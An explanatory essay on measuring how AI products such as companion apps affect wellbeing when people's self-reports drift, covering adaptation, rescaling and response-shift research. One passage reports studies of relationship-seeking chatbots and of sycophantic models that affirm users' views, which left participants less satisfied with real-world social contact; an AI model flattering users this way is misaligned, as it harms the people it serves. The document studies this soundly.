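# Measuring how AI affects wellbeing when people's self-reports drift

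## What it means for a wellbeing baseline to drift

Researchers usually measure wellbeing by asking people about their happiness, life satisfaction or loneliness. The answers are called self-reported or subjective wellbeing. Close to 90% of the member states of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, collect data on life satisfaction. Psychologists and computer scientists now put similar questions to people who use AI, including companion apps (where the user talks to a chatbot as a friend or partner), the recommender systems behind social media feeds, and general assistants such as ChatGPT. They typically ask once at the start of a study and again weeks or months later, and treat the difference between the answers as the change in wellbeing.

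That last step assumes that people judged their wellbeing in the same way both times, but often they do not. They get used to their circumstances, come to use a rating scale more generously or more strictly, and misremember how they felt before. Baseline drift is any gradual change in the standard, scale or memory against which a person judges their own wellbeing. When it occurs, a person's ratings can stay flat while their wellbeing declines, or fall even though their life has not got worse.

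### From a feeling to a number

Latent wellbeing is how well a person's life is actually going or feels. The report is the number she gives. The reporting function is the rule, usually unconscious, by which she turns her latent wellbeing into that number. The Happier Lives Institute's *The comparability of subjective scales* breaks this into two steps. She first considers how she feels, an intensity with no logical upper limit, and then fits it onto a scale that stops at 10.

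The simplest such rule is a straight line:

R = a + bW

Here R is the report and W is latent wellbeing. The term a shifts every answer up or down by the same amount, and b sets how many points R changes per unit of W. If W runs from 0 to 100 and the response scale from 0 to 10, the natural starting values are a = 0 and b = 0.1, so a W of 60 gives an R of 6.

The economists Prati and Senik (2026), in *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?*, use the same linear equation and suggest why it might shift. They suppose that people pin 0 to the worst life they think possible and 10 to the best. If both ends of that range rise by two points, someone with a latent satisfaction of 8 (also measured from 0 to 10) reports a 6, which corresponds to *a* dropping by 2. If only the top end rises, so that the scale has to cover 1.1 times the old range, the same person reports a 7.3, which corresponds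 to *b* shrinking by about 9%.

*Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* (Vanier, Oort and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from medicine. A patient rates her chronic back pain 5 out of 10, where 10 is the worst pain imaginable. Then she has renal colic, learns what very bad pain is like, and afterwards rates the same back pain 3, although her back has not improved. Health researchers call this rescaling, one of several kinds of response shift.

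The straight line is a simplification that not everyone accepts. *Evidence against the simple validity of life satisfaction scales* (Fabian, Kaiser and colleagues, 2024) lists three standard assumptions in analyses of such data: people use the scale linearly, one person's 6 matches another's, and a person's 6 today matches her own 6 last year. On linearity, *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2025) cites some evidence that the reporting function is close to a straight line. It also cites the economists Bond and Lang, who showed that almost any finding from such scales can be reversed by changing the gaps between answers while keeping their order. When we compare a person with herself, though, the shape of the reporting function matters less than whether it stays the same over time. If it is fixed and gives higher numbers for higher wellbeing, a person who gives the same answer twice had roughly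 the same W both times. Drift violates the third assumption, so replacing the straight line with another fixed curve would not correct for it.

### One answer, three histories

Suppose a user of a companion app rates her life 6 out of 10 before she starts and 6 again a year later. Let b be 0.1 throughout.

Perhaps nothing happened: a was 0 both times, and W was 60 and still is.

Perhaps W fell from 60 to 50 while she became a more lenient grader, which raised *a* from 0 to 1. She may have become more lenient because the best life she thought was open to her had also got worse. Her rating is again 1 + 0.1 × 50 = 6.

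Or perhaps her life got worse because evenings with the app replaced evenings with friends. W dropped to 50 in the spring and climbed back to 60 by the winter as she got used to the change. This is hedonic adaptation, the fading of a feeling as a person gets used to what caused it. Her scale didn't change, so her second 6 is as accurate as her first. But her circumstances are still worse than before, and a survey with only two dates missed the months when she felt worse.

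Nobody can tell from the two 6s alone which of these histories produced them. Prati and Senik make the same point about whole countries, calling adaptation and rescaling "observationally equivalent" because either can generate the same series of answers. Their starkest example is Ukraine, where average reported life satisfaction was the same in 2023, during the Russian invasion, as in 2018. They attribute this at least partly to rescaling, while other researchers have explained flat wartime averages by effects that differ from region to region.

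Drift can also hide an improvement in wellbeing. If the companion user's b fell from 0.1 to 0.08, her W could rise from 60 to 75 and she would still answer 6.

### Not noticing, regrading, misremembering

Suppose her wellbeing really did fall from 60 to 50. The news can get lost in three different places.

She may not notice the change, because ten points over a year is about a fifth of a point a week, and no week need have felt different from the one before. If she doesn't notice, she will give the same answer as always when asked how satisfied she is. This doesn't quite fit the equation R = a + bW, which assumes that she can consult W when she answers. The result looks the same as a rise in a, but it is harder to correct, because even a better question about her life as a whole will not recover something she never registered. Researchers would need some other source, such as a record of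 how she spends her time or the contrast she feels when she stops using the app.

She may notice that her wellbeing has fallen but still give the same rating, because her scale has changed. If a researcher asked her directly, she would say that last year was better, so a better question might help in this case.

She may also misremember. This doesn't affect the two 6s, since she gave each of them at the time, but it would affect her answers to questions about the past. The OECD (2025) recommends that statistical offices ask one such question, "Overall, how satisfied with your life were you one year ago?" To measure the error, Prati and Senik asked 1,647 Americans to rate their lives on a 0 to 10 scale and, two weeks later, to rate their lives as of two weeks earlier. They chose an interval so short that people's use of the scale had presumably not changed. The recalled ratings were on average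 0.12 points too low. This error is small, but it biases comparisons with the present toward improvement.

Vanier and colleagues define response shift as any observed change that isn't fully explained by a change in the thing being measured, and they distinguish it from faulty memory. People often infer how they felt in the past from how they feel now and what they believe about how they must have changed. Researchers who rely on recall have to rule out this kind of error before attributing a discrepancy to response shift.

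### The questions researchers ask

The standard life-satisfaction question, in the OECD's wording, asks how satisfied people are "with life as a whole these days", from 0 (not at all) to 10 (completely). The Cantril ladder, an older, related measure, asks people to picture a ladder whose top rung is the best possible life for them and whose bottom rung is the worst, and to say where they stand. The ladder is very prone to rescaling because people revise their idea of the best possible life over time.

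The WHO-5, a World Health Organization questionnaire, has five statements about the past two weeks, such as "I have felt calm and relaxed" and "I woke up feeling fresh and rested." Respondents rate each one from 0 ("at no time") to 5 ("all of the time"). Researchers add the five ratings and multiply by 4 to get a score from 0 to 100, where anything under 50 counts as low. Asking how often something happened probably leaves less room for rescaling than asking how satisfied someone is, although people can still change what they count as cheerful.

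On the UCLA loneliness scale, people rate how often they feel left out or lack companionship, among other things. Higher scores mean more loneliness, so a drop is an improvement.

Single mood items are the crudest and quickest instrument. In *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025), participants rated their happiness after either discussing a topic with a chatbot or writing about it in a journal. Experience sampling means asking people such questions daily or several times a day as they go about their ordinary lives.

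### Trials, panels and the size of an effect

In a randomised trial, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 UK adults talk to a language model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They randomly assigned how warm or cold each person's version of the model was. Since the groups were alike on average at the start, the researchers could attribute a difference at the end to the model. Using WHO-5 and a short depression and anxiety questionnaire, they found no difference in emotional health between people with warm and cold versions (0.00 SD, 95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05).

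SD stands for standard deviation, a measure of how spread out a group's scores are. Researchers use it as a unit to compare results from scales of different lengths. If the SD of a group's life-satisfaction answers is 2 points, an effect of 0.10 SD is 0.2 points.

In a deactivation experiment, existing users stop using a technology. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) blocked AI assistants for 625 ChatGPT users, about half of them for two weeks and the rest for one day. Loneliness fell by 0.10 SD in the two-week group relative to the one-day group.

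Even a little drift can obscure effects this small. If we again assume an SD of 2 points, the one-point shift in the companion user's scale equals 0.5 SD, five times the effect that Zhao and colleagues found. Even a memory error of 0.12 points would equal 0.06 SD, more than half that effect. Drift of this size will distort a trial's result unless it affects both groups equally.

A panel study follows the same people over time without assigning them to different conditions. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a platform for talking to invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about 12 months later. People who were still heavily engaged with chatbots at the second survey reported lower wellbeing, even after adjusting for their wellbeing at the first. The design covers a whole year of real use, but it cannot show what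 caused what. The follow-up survey measured later engagement, time spent with other people and later wellbeing all at once, so people whose lives were going badly may have turned to chatbots more. Nearly two thirds of the original sample had also dropped out, and statistical corrections can only partly make up for this. The reporting function, which is how people turn their wellbeing into a score, could also have changed over the year.

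### Why AI products sharpen the problem

Of the 1,131 Character.AI users surveyed for *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), 49.9% had been on the platform for more than a year. Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues point out in *Long-term Measurements* (2026) that controlled trials of chatbots typically last weeks, and they argue that some effects of AI become visible only over long use. Their example is a user who brings up signs of poor mental health ten times, which may be curiosity if it happens in one conversation but may be a warning if it is spread over ten weekly sessions. This matters for many people, since a third of the UK adults in Kirk and colleagues' sample had turned to AI for company or emotional support in the previous year.

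Chatbots also change over time. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 on how strongly they behaved as if seeking a relationship with the user. On a scale from 1 to 10, the scores rose by 0.95 points a year. Someone who answered a survey in 2023 and again in 2025 was in effect using a different chatbot the second time.

AI may also change what people expect of each other. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had people discuss personal matters over three weeks with either a sycophantic model, which affirmed their views, or a neutral one. The sycophantic group reported less satisfaction with their real-world social contact (5.51 versus 5.70 on a 7-point scale), though the time they spent with others did not detectably drop. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that effortless understanding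 from a machine can "raise the bar" for human relationships. One participant interviewed for *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026) preferred relationships with AI because it is "always positive".

That gap of 0.19 points is ambiguous in the same way as the companion user's 6. Participants may have enjoyed time with friends less, or they may have enjoyed it as much as ever but rated it more strictly. If the second is right, the product changed how people used the rating scale in only one arm of the trial. This is treatment-induced rescaling, and it leaves researchers comparing two groups who no longer mean the same thing by the same number.

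### Where researchers part ways

Some researchers hold that people do adapt, so the companion user's second 6 means the same as her first and can be taken at face value. Others hold that people change how they use the scale, so her second 6 may well stand for a 50. Advocates of experience sampling would rather ask her many times how she feels at that moment than ask her to sum up her life. Some philosophers and economists think that even well-measured feelings cannot settle whether her life has gone well, because people can learn to be content with very little.

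Much of the disagreement is about questions that evidence can at least partly answer. Can a researcher detect a change in how people use the response scale and correct for it? Does random assignment cancel all of the drift, or only the part that both groups share? Do users who give up the AI for a while discover something they had stopped noticing? How much weight should a user's approval get once the system has changed what she wants? How large and how long must a study be to detect a loss of a few points a year?

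## The view that people adapt and their reports can be believed

If the companion user answers 6 twice, a year apart, the simplest explanation is that she felt about the same both times. People who hold this view can accept that her life changed in between. They think people adapt to changes but keep using the scale in much the same way, so an unchanged report usually reflects unchanged latent wellbeing.

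### The hedonic treadmill

The psychologists Philip Brickman and Donald Campbell named the hedonic treadmill in 1971. It is the idea that people react to good and bad events for a short time and then return to neutral, much as they stop noticing a constant smell. Diener, Lucas and Scollon (2006) point out in *Beyond the Hedonic Treadmill* that, if this is right, efforts to become happier are futile in the long run, and people keep making them only because they wrongly expect the next goal or relationship to be different.

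In 1978 Brickman and two colleagues interviewed 22 people who had won the lottery within the previous year and a half, 29 who had become paraplegic or quadriplegic in accidents within the previous year, and 22 controls. On a scale from 0 to 5, the winners rated their present happiness 4.00 on average and the controls 3.82, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The accident victims averaged 2.96, still above the midpoint.

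The study is weak evidence that humans get used to almost anything, although it became a classic and many readers took it that way. The researchers had no ratings from before the win or the accident, so they could not observe anyone returning to a baseline. Diener and colleagues later calculated that the gap between the accident victims and the controls was about 0.75 standard deviations, which most psychologists would call large. An average above the midpoint doesn't suggest a recovery either, because most people rate themselves above neutral.

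### A moving reference point

The idea is easier to examine as arithmetic. Let c stand for a person's circumstances and r for her reference point, the level of circumstances she has come to treat as normal. How she feels depends on the gap between them:

W = c − r

Each month r moves a share α of the way towards c:

new r = old r + α(c − old r)

If α is 1, she is completely used to a change after one month. If α is 0, she never gets used to it.

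Frederick and Loewenstein (1999), in *Hedonic Adaptation*, give the example of an encyclopedia salesman whose reference point moves halfway toward that day's sales each day (α = 0.5). He is used to selling 3 sets a day, so selling 5 on Tuesday feels like +2. He sells 12 on Wednesday and 4 on Thursday, which brings his reference point to 6, so selling 5 on Friday feels like −1. He sells 5 again on Saturday and Sunday, and by Sunday the feeling has shrunk to −0.25.

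In this simple version, an average day feels neutral. Frederick and Loewenstein object that an average pizza can still taste good, so they suggest adding a constant for how pleasant an ordinary experience is. For the companion user, the constant would be 60, her usual level of wellbeing.

Suppose her circumstances get worse by 12 points, either all at once or by 1 point a month for a year, and α is 0.5 a month. The table shows how far below her usual level she feels in each case.

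| Month | Felt loss, sudden fall of 12 | Felt loss, fall of 1 a month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 1 |
| 2 | 6 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.75 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 1.88 |
| 6 | 0.38 | 1.97 |
| 12 | 0.01 | just under 2 |

In the slow case, her circumstances fall by another point each month, but she also gets used to half of the gap she felt the month before. The gap stops growing when these two amounts are equal, at 1/α = 1/0.5 = 2 points. Her circumstances fall by 12 points over the year, but she never feels more than 2 points worse. If she converts feelings into ratings as before, at a tenth of a rating point per point of wellbeing, her wellbeing of 58 becomes 5.8, and she answers 6.

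The slow decline does her as much harm overall as the sudden one. Each lost point lowers her wellbeing by 1 point in the first month, half a point in the second, a quarter in the third, and so on, which adds up to 2. Twelve lost points therefore add up to a loss of 24, whether she loses them together or one by one. But a sudden loss gives her a terrible month with an obvious cause, while a slow one makes for a slightly disappointing year that she would have trouble tracing to an app.

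Slow harm is harder to feel when people adapt quickly, and an α of 0.5 a month is fast. Lucas, one of the psychologists behind the later research on adaptation, found that the boost from getting married fades within a couple of years, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *New Study Reports on the State of Human Happiness*. If nine tenths of a boost disappears in two years, α is only about 0.09 a month. At that rate, the same slow decline would leave the companion user feeling about 7.5 points worse after a year. Her rating would be close to 5.25, and she might well answer 5. The right α for companion apps is unknown, though the appeal of relationship-seeking chatbots does fade over a few weeks of use.

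Progressive disease is a real example of slow decline. Frederick and Loewenstein found less evidence of adaptation to multiple sclerosis or rheumatoid arthritis than to paralysis, which usually stays constant after the accident. They point out that patients with progressive diseases may be adapting all the time, but not fast enough to keep up with new symptoms.

They also distinguish a moving reference point from desensitisation, in which a person reacts less to everything. A newly jailed man in a seven-foot cell is so miserable that a nine-foot cell would hardly seem better. Once his reference point has moved, he feels less miserable and cares a good deal about the extra two feet. If he has instead become desensitised, he also feels less miserable but doesn't care which cell he gets. The distinction matters for studies that take an AI product away from its users. Someone whose reference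 point has moved should feel the difference clearly, while someone who has become desensitised may hardly react.

### Easterlin's paradox

The same reasoning has been most influential in economics. In 1974 Richard Easterlin observed that richer people are happier than poorer people at any given time, but a country's average happiness does not rise as it gets richer. In the United States, reported happiness has stayed flat or fallen slightly over roughly seven decades in which real incomes more than tripled.

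Easterlin accepted the flat line as accurate. In a passage from 1995 that Prati and Senik quote, he argued that the material norms by which people judge their lives rise "in the same proportion as the actual income". In the model, this means r rises with c. r can also rise because of other people. A pay rise feels like less of an improvement once everyone else has had one.

He later noticed that people tend to say they were less happy in the past, although the ratings they gave then were just as high. This fits less easily with the treadmill. Its defenders say people misremember: when asked how happy they were years ago, they think of their smaller house and older car and infer that they must have been less satisfied. The rival explanation is that people remember correctly but have changed how they use the scale.

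Some researchers dispute that there is a paradox. Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers argued in 2008 that Japan's flat trend in life satisfaction was partly an artefact of changes in the survey questions. In periods when the questions stayed the same, satisfaction rose with national income. Easterlin has replied that such critics are picking up short-run fluctuations, while his claim is about long-run trends.

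Comparisons between countries are a bigger problem for the strict version of the theory. Diener and colleagues cite a review which found that a country's level of wealth strongly predicted its wellbeing, while growth in wealth had inconsistent effects. If people adapted completely, only changes in their circumstances would affect how they feel, and a country that had been rich for decades would be no happier than one that had been poor for decades.

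### What researchers found when they followed people for years

Large panel studies let researchers compare the same people's ratings before an event and long afterwards, which Brickman could not do. The results depend heavily on the event.

Marriage fits the hedonic treadmill best. In *Reexamining Adaptation and the Set Point Model of Happiness*, Lucas, Clark and colleagues (2003) used 15 years of data on more than 24,000 people and found that, on average, they reacted to a change in marital status and then moved back towards their earlier level of life satisfaction. Widowed people took about eight years to recover, and did not quite recover fully.

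The evidence on unemployment fits badly with the view that people adapt. Clark, Diener and colleagues (2008), in *Lags and Leads in Life Satisfaction*, found little sign that men get used to being unemployed. Diener and colleagues add that satisfaction seems to stay lower even after people find another job, and they don't know why.

Researchers disagree about how much people adapt to disability. Lucas used two national panels, one of which followed 679 people for about seven years before and seven years after they became disabled. He found moderate to large drops in life satisfaction and very little recovery. People certified as fully disabled ended up 1.20 SD below their earlier level. But Andrew Oswald and Nattavudh Powdthavee analysed one of the same datasets with a different statistical model and found considerable adaptation. Since experts disagree even about disability, the rate at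 which people adapt to something as mild as an app is uncertain too.

Better data have changed the findings even for lottery winners. In a study published in 2020, Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini surveyed Swedish lottery players 5 to 22 years after the draw. People who had won large prizes were more satisfied with their lives than matched players who hadn't, and the difference did not shrink with time. The effects on happiness and mental health were smaller.

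A similar split between satisfaction and mood appears across many events. *Subjective well-being and adaptation to life events* (Luhmann, Hofmann and colleagues, 2012) combined longitudinal data on 65,911 people from 188 publications, covering four family events and four work events. Luhmann and colleagues found that most events affected cognitive wellbeing (how people judge their lives) more strongly and consistently than affective wellbeing (how they feel from day to day). Researchers who ask only about mood might therefore conclude that an AI product's effects had worn off when its users were still less satisfied with their lives.

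Averages can also hide large changes in individuals. After marriage, some people stayed happier for years and others had a lasting drop in satisfaction, and the two groups roughly cancelled out. Diener and colleagues describe another German analysis in which 24% of people changed significantly between the first five and last five years of a 17-year period, and about 9% changed by around two standard deviations or more. A flat average among companion app users could include some people whom the app helped and others whom it harmed.

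This evidence weakens the original treadmill theory but strengthens the case for believing reports. If people always adjusted their scales to suit their circumstances, the ratings of disabled and unemployed people would have recovered along with everyone else's, but they stayed down for years. Some rescaling may still have occurred, which would make the true losses even larger than the reported ones, but it can't have been strong enough to hide the losses.

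### Can the numbers be trusted?

Defenders of plain self-reports also point to how consistent people's answers are over time. In an Australian panel, people's reported life satisfaction correlated 0.61 with their answers two years later and 0.43 with their answers eight years later, where 1 would mean a perfect match. In a German panel the figures were 0.51 and 0.37. These correlations are reasonably high given that many people's lives changed in the meantime, and arbitrary answers would not produce them.

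But this kind of consistency can't rule out drift. A correlation depends on whether the people who score high the first time also score high the second time. If everyone became one point more lenient, the correlation would not change.

A better test is whether people's ratings predict what they do. Kaiser and Oswald (2022), in *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, analysed about 700,000 observations from long-running surveys in Germany, the UK and Australia. They looked at hospital visits and at what they call "get-me-out-of-here actions", which were moving house, separating from a partner and changing jobs. In 9 of 12 comparisons, a single satisfaction rating predicted the next year's outcome better than a set of economic and social variables that included income, education and employment. Some of the differences were small. For separations in Germany, the model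 with the rating explained 15.4% of the variation, compared with 15.1% for the model with the economic and social variables. Both models also included age, survey year and stable differences between people, so the rating alone explained only part of the 15.4%.

The most important result here is that people were more likely to leave their job or home the year after they rated it lower than they usually did. That would be surprising if people's scales changed a lot from one survey to the next.

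Slow drift could still escape this test. Kaiser and Oswald adjusted for the year of each survey, which removes any change in scale use that all respondents had in common. Another problem is that people decide whether to leave something partly by comparing it with what they think they could have instead. If the companion user has come to expect less from friendship, that may lead her both to rate her life 6 and to keep using the app. Her behaviour would then match her rating even though her wellbeing had fallen.

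In *Are They Really That Happy?*, Lacey, Fagerlin and colleagues (2008) examined whether patients and healthy people use the rating scale differently. It is well known that people with a chronic illness rate life with that illness more highly than healthy people do. Patients may know something that healthy people don't, or they may simply give a higher number to the same quality of life.

To find out, the team recruited 265 people with lung disease, 366 with diabetes and 456 with neither. Everyone rated the quality of life in 23 situations, from dandruff to paralysis below the neck, and then in a described case of lung disease and one of diabetes. The scale ran from 0 (no better than death) to 100 (ideal). The researchers then put each person's ratings in order and let them make changes.

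Patients ranked their own disease higher on the list than non-patients did. If they thought just as badly of it as everyone else but had started rating more generously, they should have given everything higher numbers and left their disease in the same place in the ranking. Their average rating across the whole list was also no higher than that of non-patients, and their top and bottom ratings were nearly identical (about 93 and 8 or 9 in every group). People with lung disease and people with diabetes each rated the other group's disease no differently than healthy people did.

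Non-patients rated their own lives 82.7 on average and life with the described lung condition 54.4, so they expected the condition to lower their rating by about 28 points. Patients who said their own disease was similar to the description rated their lives 72.3, about 10 points below the non-patients. By this rough comparison, the illness did make people's lives worse, but by only a little over a third as much as non-patients expected.

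This is probably the best evidence that adaptation is more than a change in how people use the scale. It counts strongly against the idea that illness makes people more generous in all their ratings. But Lacey and colleagues compared different people at one time and did not follow anyone as they fell ill, and a patient could use one standard for a list of imagined lives and another for her own. They cite an experiment in which older adults rated their health higher when the top of the scale was perfect health "for someone your age" than when it was perfect health for a 20-year-old. When the question didn't specify an age, people answered as if it meant their own. The team had also reported, in *It must be awful for them* (2006), that ratings of health conditions depend on the rater's perspective and the context of the task.

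Some evidence for real adaptation doesn't rely on ratings. Frederick and Loewenstein describe an experiment in which veterans put a finger in hot water. Those with more severe past injuries took longer to call it painful (10.1 seconds against 4.7) and kept the finger in longer (58 seconds against 27). This suggests they felt less pain, although they may also have believed more strongly that people should put up with pain.

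Physical measures sometimes show strain that people don't report, though. In one study of prisons, inmates in more crowded conditions had sweatier palms, a sign of stress, but did not describe their surroundings as more crowded. In another, the more crowded inmates had higher blood pressure but reported no more anxiety or depression.

### If she has adapted, is she no worse off?

If defenders of self-reports are right about the companion user, she has got used to seeing her friends less than she did a year ago and really does feel as good as before. She may still be worse off.

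If wellbeing consists entirely of feelings, she isn't worse off now, although she was for a while. This view is consistent, but its implications are uncomfortable. In the model with α = 0.5, a permanent loss of 12 points costs her 24 points of felt wellbeing in total. Nearly all of that comes within a few months, so the total is practically the same whether she lives with the loss for one year or for forty. By the same logic, a doctor who cured a patient of a lifelong condition would deserve credit for only a few months of relief.

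Defenders can reply that full adaptation is rarer than the model assumes. People's ratings stay lower after serious losses such as unemployment, so a survey will pick up at least part of that harm. The reply is weaker for smaller losses, such as losing a few evenings a week with friends, because people may adapt to them fully.

Much of this depends on whether latent wellbeing means how well the companion user's life is going or how well it feels to her. Adaptation can make the two diverge, because c can stay low permanently while W returns to its starting level. A researcher could believe her every time she reports a 6 and still want a separate record of how often she sees her friends.

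## The view that people change how they use the scale

Many psychologists and health researchers think people revise their idea of what a 6 is as they learn things and as their lives change. They therefore doubt that a researcher can treat the companion user's two 6s as equal, because doing so assumes that a 6 meant the same thing to her both times.

### Trainees who thought less of their former selves

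The term "response shift" comes from a training course that seemed to backfire. In the 1970s, the psychologist George Howard and his colleagues evaluated an Air Force communication workshop meant to make people less dogmatic. Participants rated their own dogmatism before and after it, and the ratings went up. Nimon and Allen (2007) report in *A Review of the Retrospective Pretest* that the team then interviewed the participants, in a series of studies published in 1979. The participants explained that the workshop had changed their minds about how dogmatic they had been to begin with.

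The team then ran the workshop again with two groups. One group rated their dogmatism before and after the workshop and showed no change. The other group rated, at the end, how dogmatic they were now and how dogmatic they had been before the workshop (health researchers call the second question a then-test). In that group, 71% reported becoming less dogmatic. The two groups' ratings of their present selves did not differ significantly, so the different results came from how they rated their past selves.

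This doesn't tell us which group was right, because people who have just sat through a workshop may want to believe it helped. Howard's team therefore turned to skills that other people could judge. In one study they randomly assigned women to a control group or to groups that taught skills such as assertiveness, and scored their spoken responses to eight recorded situations before and after. Only the trained women revised their view of where they had started. The change they reported from that revised starting point also matched the scored responses better than the ordinary before-and-after difference did.

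In another study, students interviewed volunteer clients before and after a semester-long course in helping skills. Judges who rated the interviews saw an improvement. The students also saw one when they re-rated their starting level at the end, but comparing their original ratings with their final ones showed no overall improvement.

The team also asked these students to recall the ratings they had given at the start, and on average the students were almost exactly right. They no longer agreed with those ratings, and bad memory can't easily explain the disagreement.

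People can remember their original rating and still be wrong to revise it. The psychologist Michael Ross described a study-skills course that had no effect on students' skills. Students who rated themselves 6 out of 10 at the end recalled starting at 4, apparently because they assumed the course must have helped. The two cases differ in their outside evidence, since Howard's judges saw an improvement and Ross's tests showed none. Nobody can score the companion user's happiness from outside in the same way.

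A course on listening teaches students what good listening is, so they have a good reason to revise how they rate themselves. It is less clear that a companion app teaches people what a good life is, though it may well teach them to expect quick and patient replies.

### Recalibration, reprioritisation and reconceptualisation

Robert Golembiewski, Keith Billingsley and Samuel Yeager, working separately from Howard, had noticed a similar problem in 1976 while studying programmes meant to improve how organisations work. They distinguished alpha, beta and gamma change. Suppose employees rate their trust in managers before and after such a programme, and the ratings rise. If they trust their managers more, that is alpha change. If they have only started to call a modest amount of trust "high", that is beta change. If they used to take trust to mean that managers didn't lie and now take it to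 mean that managers share bad news early, that is gamma change. A researcher can be confident of alpha change only after ruling out the other two.

In 1999 the health researchers Mirjam Sprangers and Carolyn Schwartz combined these ideas. They defined response shift as a change in the meaning of a person's self-evaluation, and listed three possible causes.

Recalibration is another name for rescaling. Suppose the companion user rates how well her friends support her. At first, she would give a 10 to a friend who rang back the same evening. After a year with an app that replies within seconds at three in the morning, she would give a 10 only for that level of availability. Her friends ring back as promptly as ever and she feels just as supported by them, but her rating of them drops from 7 to 5.

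Reprioritisation is a change in how much each part of life matters to a person. Suppose her overall rating is a weighted average of her ratings of three areas.

| | Rating at the start | Weight at the start | Rating a year later | Weight a year later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friends | 6 | 0.5 | 4 | 0.2 |
| Work | 5 | 0.3 | 5 | 0.3 |
| Evenings at home | 7 | 0.2 | 7 | 0.5 |
| Life as a whole | 5.9 | | 5.8 | |

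She answers 6 both times. Her friendships have clearly got worse, but they matter less to her now, and her evenings at home, which she spends with the app, matter more. With the old weights, her second average would have been 4.9 and she would have answered 5.

Reconceptualisation is a change in what a respondent takes a question to be about. Suppose a loneliness questionnaire asks a woman how often she lacks companionship. At first she counts only people as company. A year later she also counts the chatbot she uses, so she says she rarely lacks companionship, even though she spends as many evenings without another person as before.

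### Measurement error or real change?

The last two examples are awkward because it isn't clear that she has made a mistake. She may really care less about friends now, and a chatbot may really be company.

Psychiatrists face the same difficulty. In *Testing for response shift in treatment evaluation of change in self‐reported psychopathology*, Carlier, van Eeden and colleagues (2019) analysed questionnaires that 206 Dutch outpatients completed before treatment and about 19 weeks later on average. The patients' distress scores fell from 66.7 to 57.3 on a scale that runs to 148. Carlier and colleagues found signs of reconceptualisation in the questions about mood and of reprioritisation in those about bodily and cognitive problems, but no recalibration. Their statistical model fitted the mood answers poorly, so these findings are tentative. They left open whether such a shift is a bias in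 the evaluation or an intended effect of treatment. For example, a patient who comes to see her bad sleep as part of her depression will answer differently afterwards, but she may well understand her illness better.

Peter Ubel, Yvette Peeters and Dylan Smith argued in 2010 that researchers should stop using the term "response shift" because it covers both measurement errors, such as recalibration, and real causes of a better or worse life, such as hedonic adaptation. A report of a "response shift" in cancer patients therefore doesn't show whether the patients feel better. Sprangers and Schwartz replied that critics should not discard what was valuable along with what was flawed, and that the field could become clearer by building on its existing approaches. Ubel and Smith then asked why changing the flawed part should have to harm the valuable part.

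The critics seem to have won this argument, at least on the main point. In 2021 Vanier and colleagues, including Sprangers, narrowed the definition of response shift to changes in people's answers that a change in the thing measured doesn't fully explain. Recalibration, reprioritisation and reconceptualisation now count as possible causes of a response shift rather than as response shifts themselves.

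The definition is easy to write down using the reporting function R = a + bW, with subscripts 1 and 2 for the two surveys:

R₂ − R₁ = b₁(W₂ − W₁) + (a₂ − a₁) + (b₂ − b₁)W₂

The first term on the right is the change in her answers that comes from a change in her wellbeing. The rest is response shift. If the companion user's wellbeing falls by 10 while she becomes a point more lenient, the first term is −1 and the second is +1, so they cancel.

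This also separates rescaling from adaptation exactly. When she adapts, W changes while *a* and b stay the same, so her answers remain accurate. When she rescales, *a* or b changes, so her answers can change when her feelings haven't, or stay the same when they have.

Vanier and colleagues make the same distinction in their model of illness, in which an event or accumulated experience prompts a patient to cope in various ways. A response shift occurs if coping only leads her to describe the same tiredness as mild, but not if she seeks support and becomes less tired as a result. The researchers assume that the experience is powerful enough to change how people see the questions. This is plausible for cancer, but it is an open question for a year of chatting to an app.

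A changed standard can also change the feeling itself. Someone stuck at home during a lockdown might remind herself that she is at least healthy. She then judges her life by an easier standard and may feel better because of it. Similarly, if the companion user's friends now seem slow to her and she enjoys their company less, the drop from 7 to 5 is partly a real loss.

Reprioritisation remains the hardest case for the stricter definition. If researchers want to measure how her life is going by her current values, her average of 5.8 is correct and there has been no response shift. If they want to measure it by a fixed set of weights, there has been a response shift of almost a full point. They have to decide which they mean before they collect the data, but the usual life-satisfaction question leaves that choice to the respondent. Vanier and colleagues acknowledge a related tension with disabled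 writers who say that living with a disability can change what a good life is for a person, which is hard to accommodate in a definition that compares people's answers with a fixed target.

### How often patients' answers shift, and by how much

Nearly all the systematic evidence comes from health research. Sawatzky, Sajobi and colleagues (2023), in *Response shift results of quantitative research using patient-reported outcome measures*, reviewed 150 studies, of which 130 (87%) reported at least one response shift. Most studies looked for many possible shifts at once, which made finding at least one more likely. Across all the studies, researchers tested for 4,868 possible shifts and found 793, or about 16%.

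How often researchers find a shift depends heavily on the method. Those who asked patients to re-rate their earlier state found one in 39% of their tests, while those who looked for changes in the statistical structure of the answers found one in 8%. For reprioritisation and reconceptualisation, the structural methods found a shift in only 3.7% of tests, which is no more than false alarms would produce if every test used the conventional 5% threshold. But these methods can miss many shifts, because they only work if a shift affects a minority of the questions and a majority of the people.

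The median recalibration was mostly between 0.20 and 0.30 SD where Sawatzky and colleagues could calculate its size. Other kinds of response shift rarely exceeded 0.15 SD. A shift of 0.20 SD would hardly have hidden the 1.20 SD loss among people certified as fully disabled, but it is twice the 0.10 SD effect on loneliness that Zhao and colleagues found.

These medians may be too high for this purpose. The review ignored the direction of each shift, counting both −0.2 and +0.2 as 0.2, so chance alone produces a positive number. In a study of 50 patients whose standards had not changed, the typical recalibration would still be about 0.1 SD. Consistent with this, the median was 0.26 SD in the smallest studies, with fewer than 57 people, and 0.15 to 0.20 SD in those with more than 254. Almost all the studies were also of people with a medical condition, who have had more reason to rethink their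 lives than most chatbot users. However, opposite shifts in different patients can cancel out in a group average, so individual shifts may be larger than these figures.

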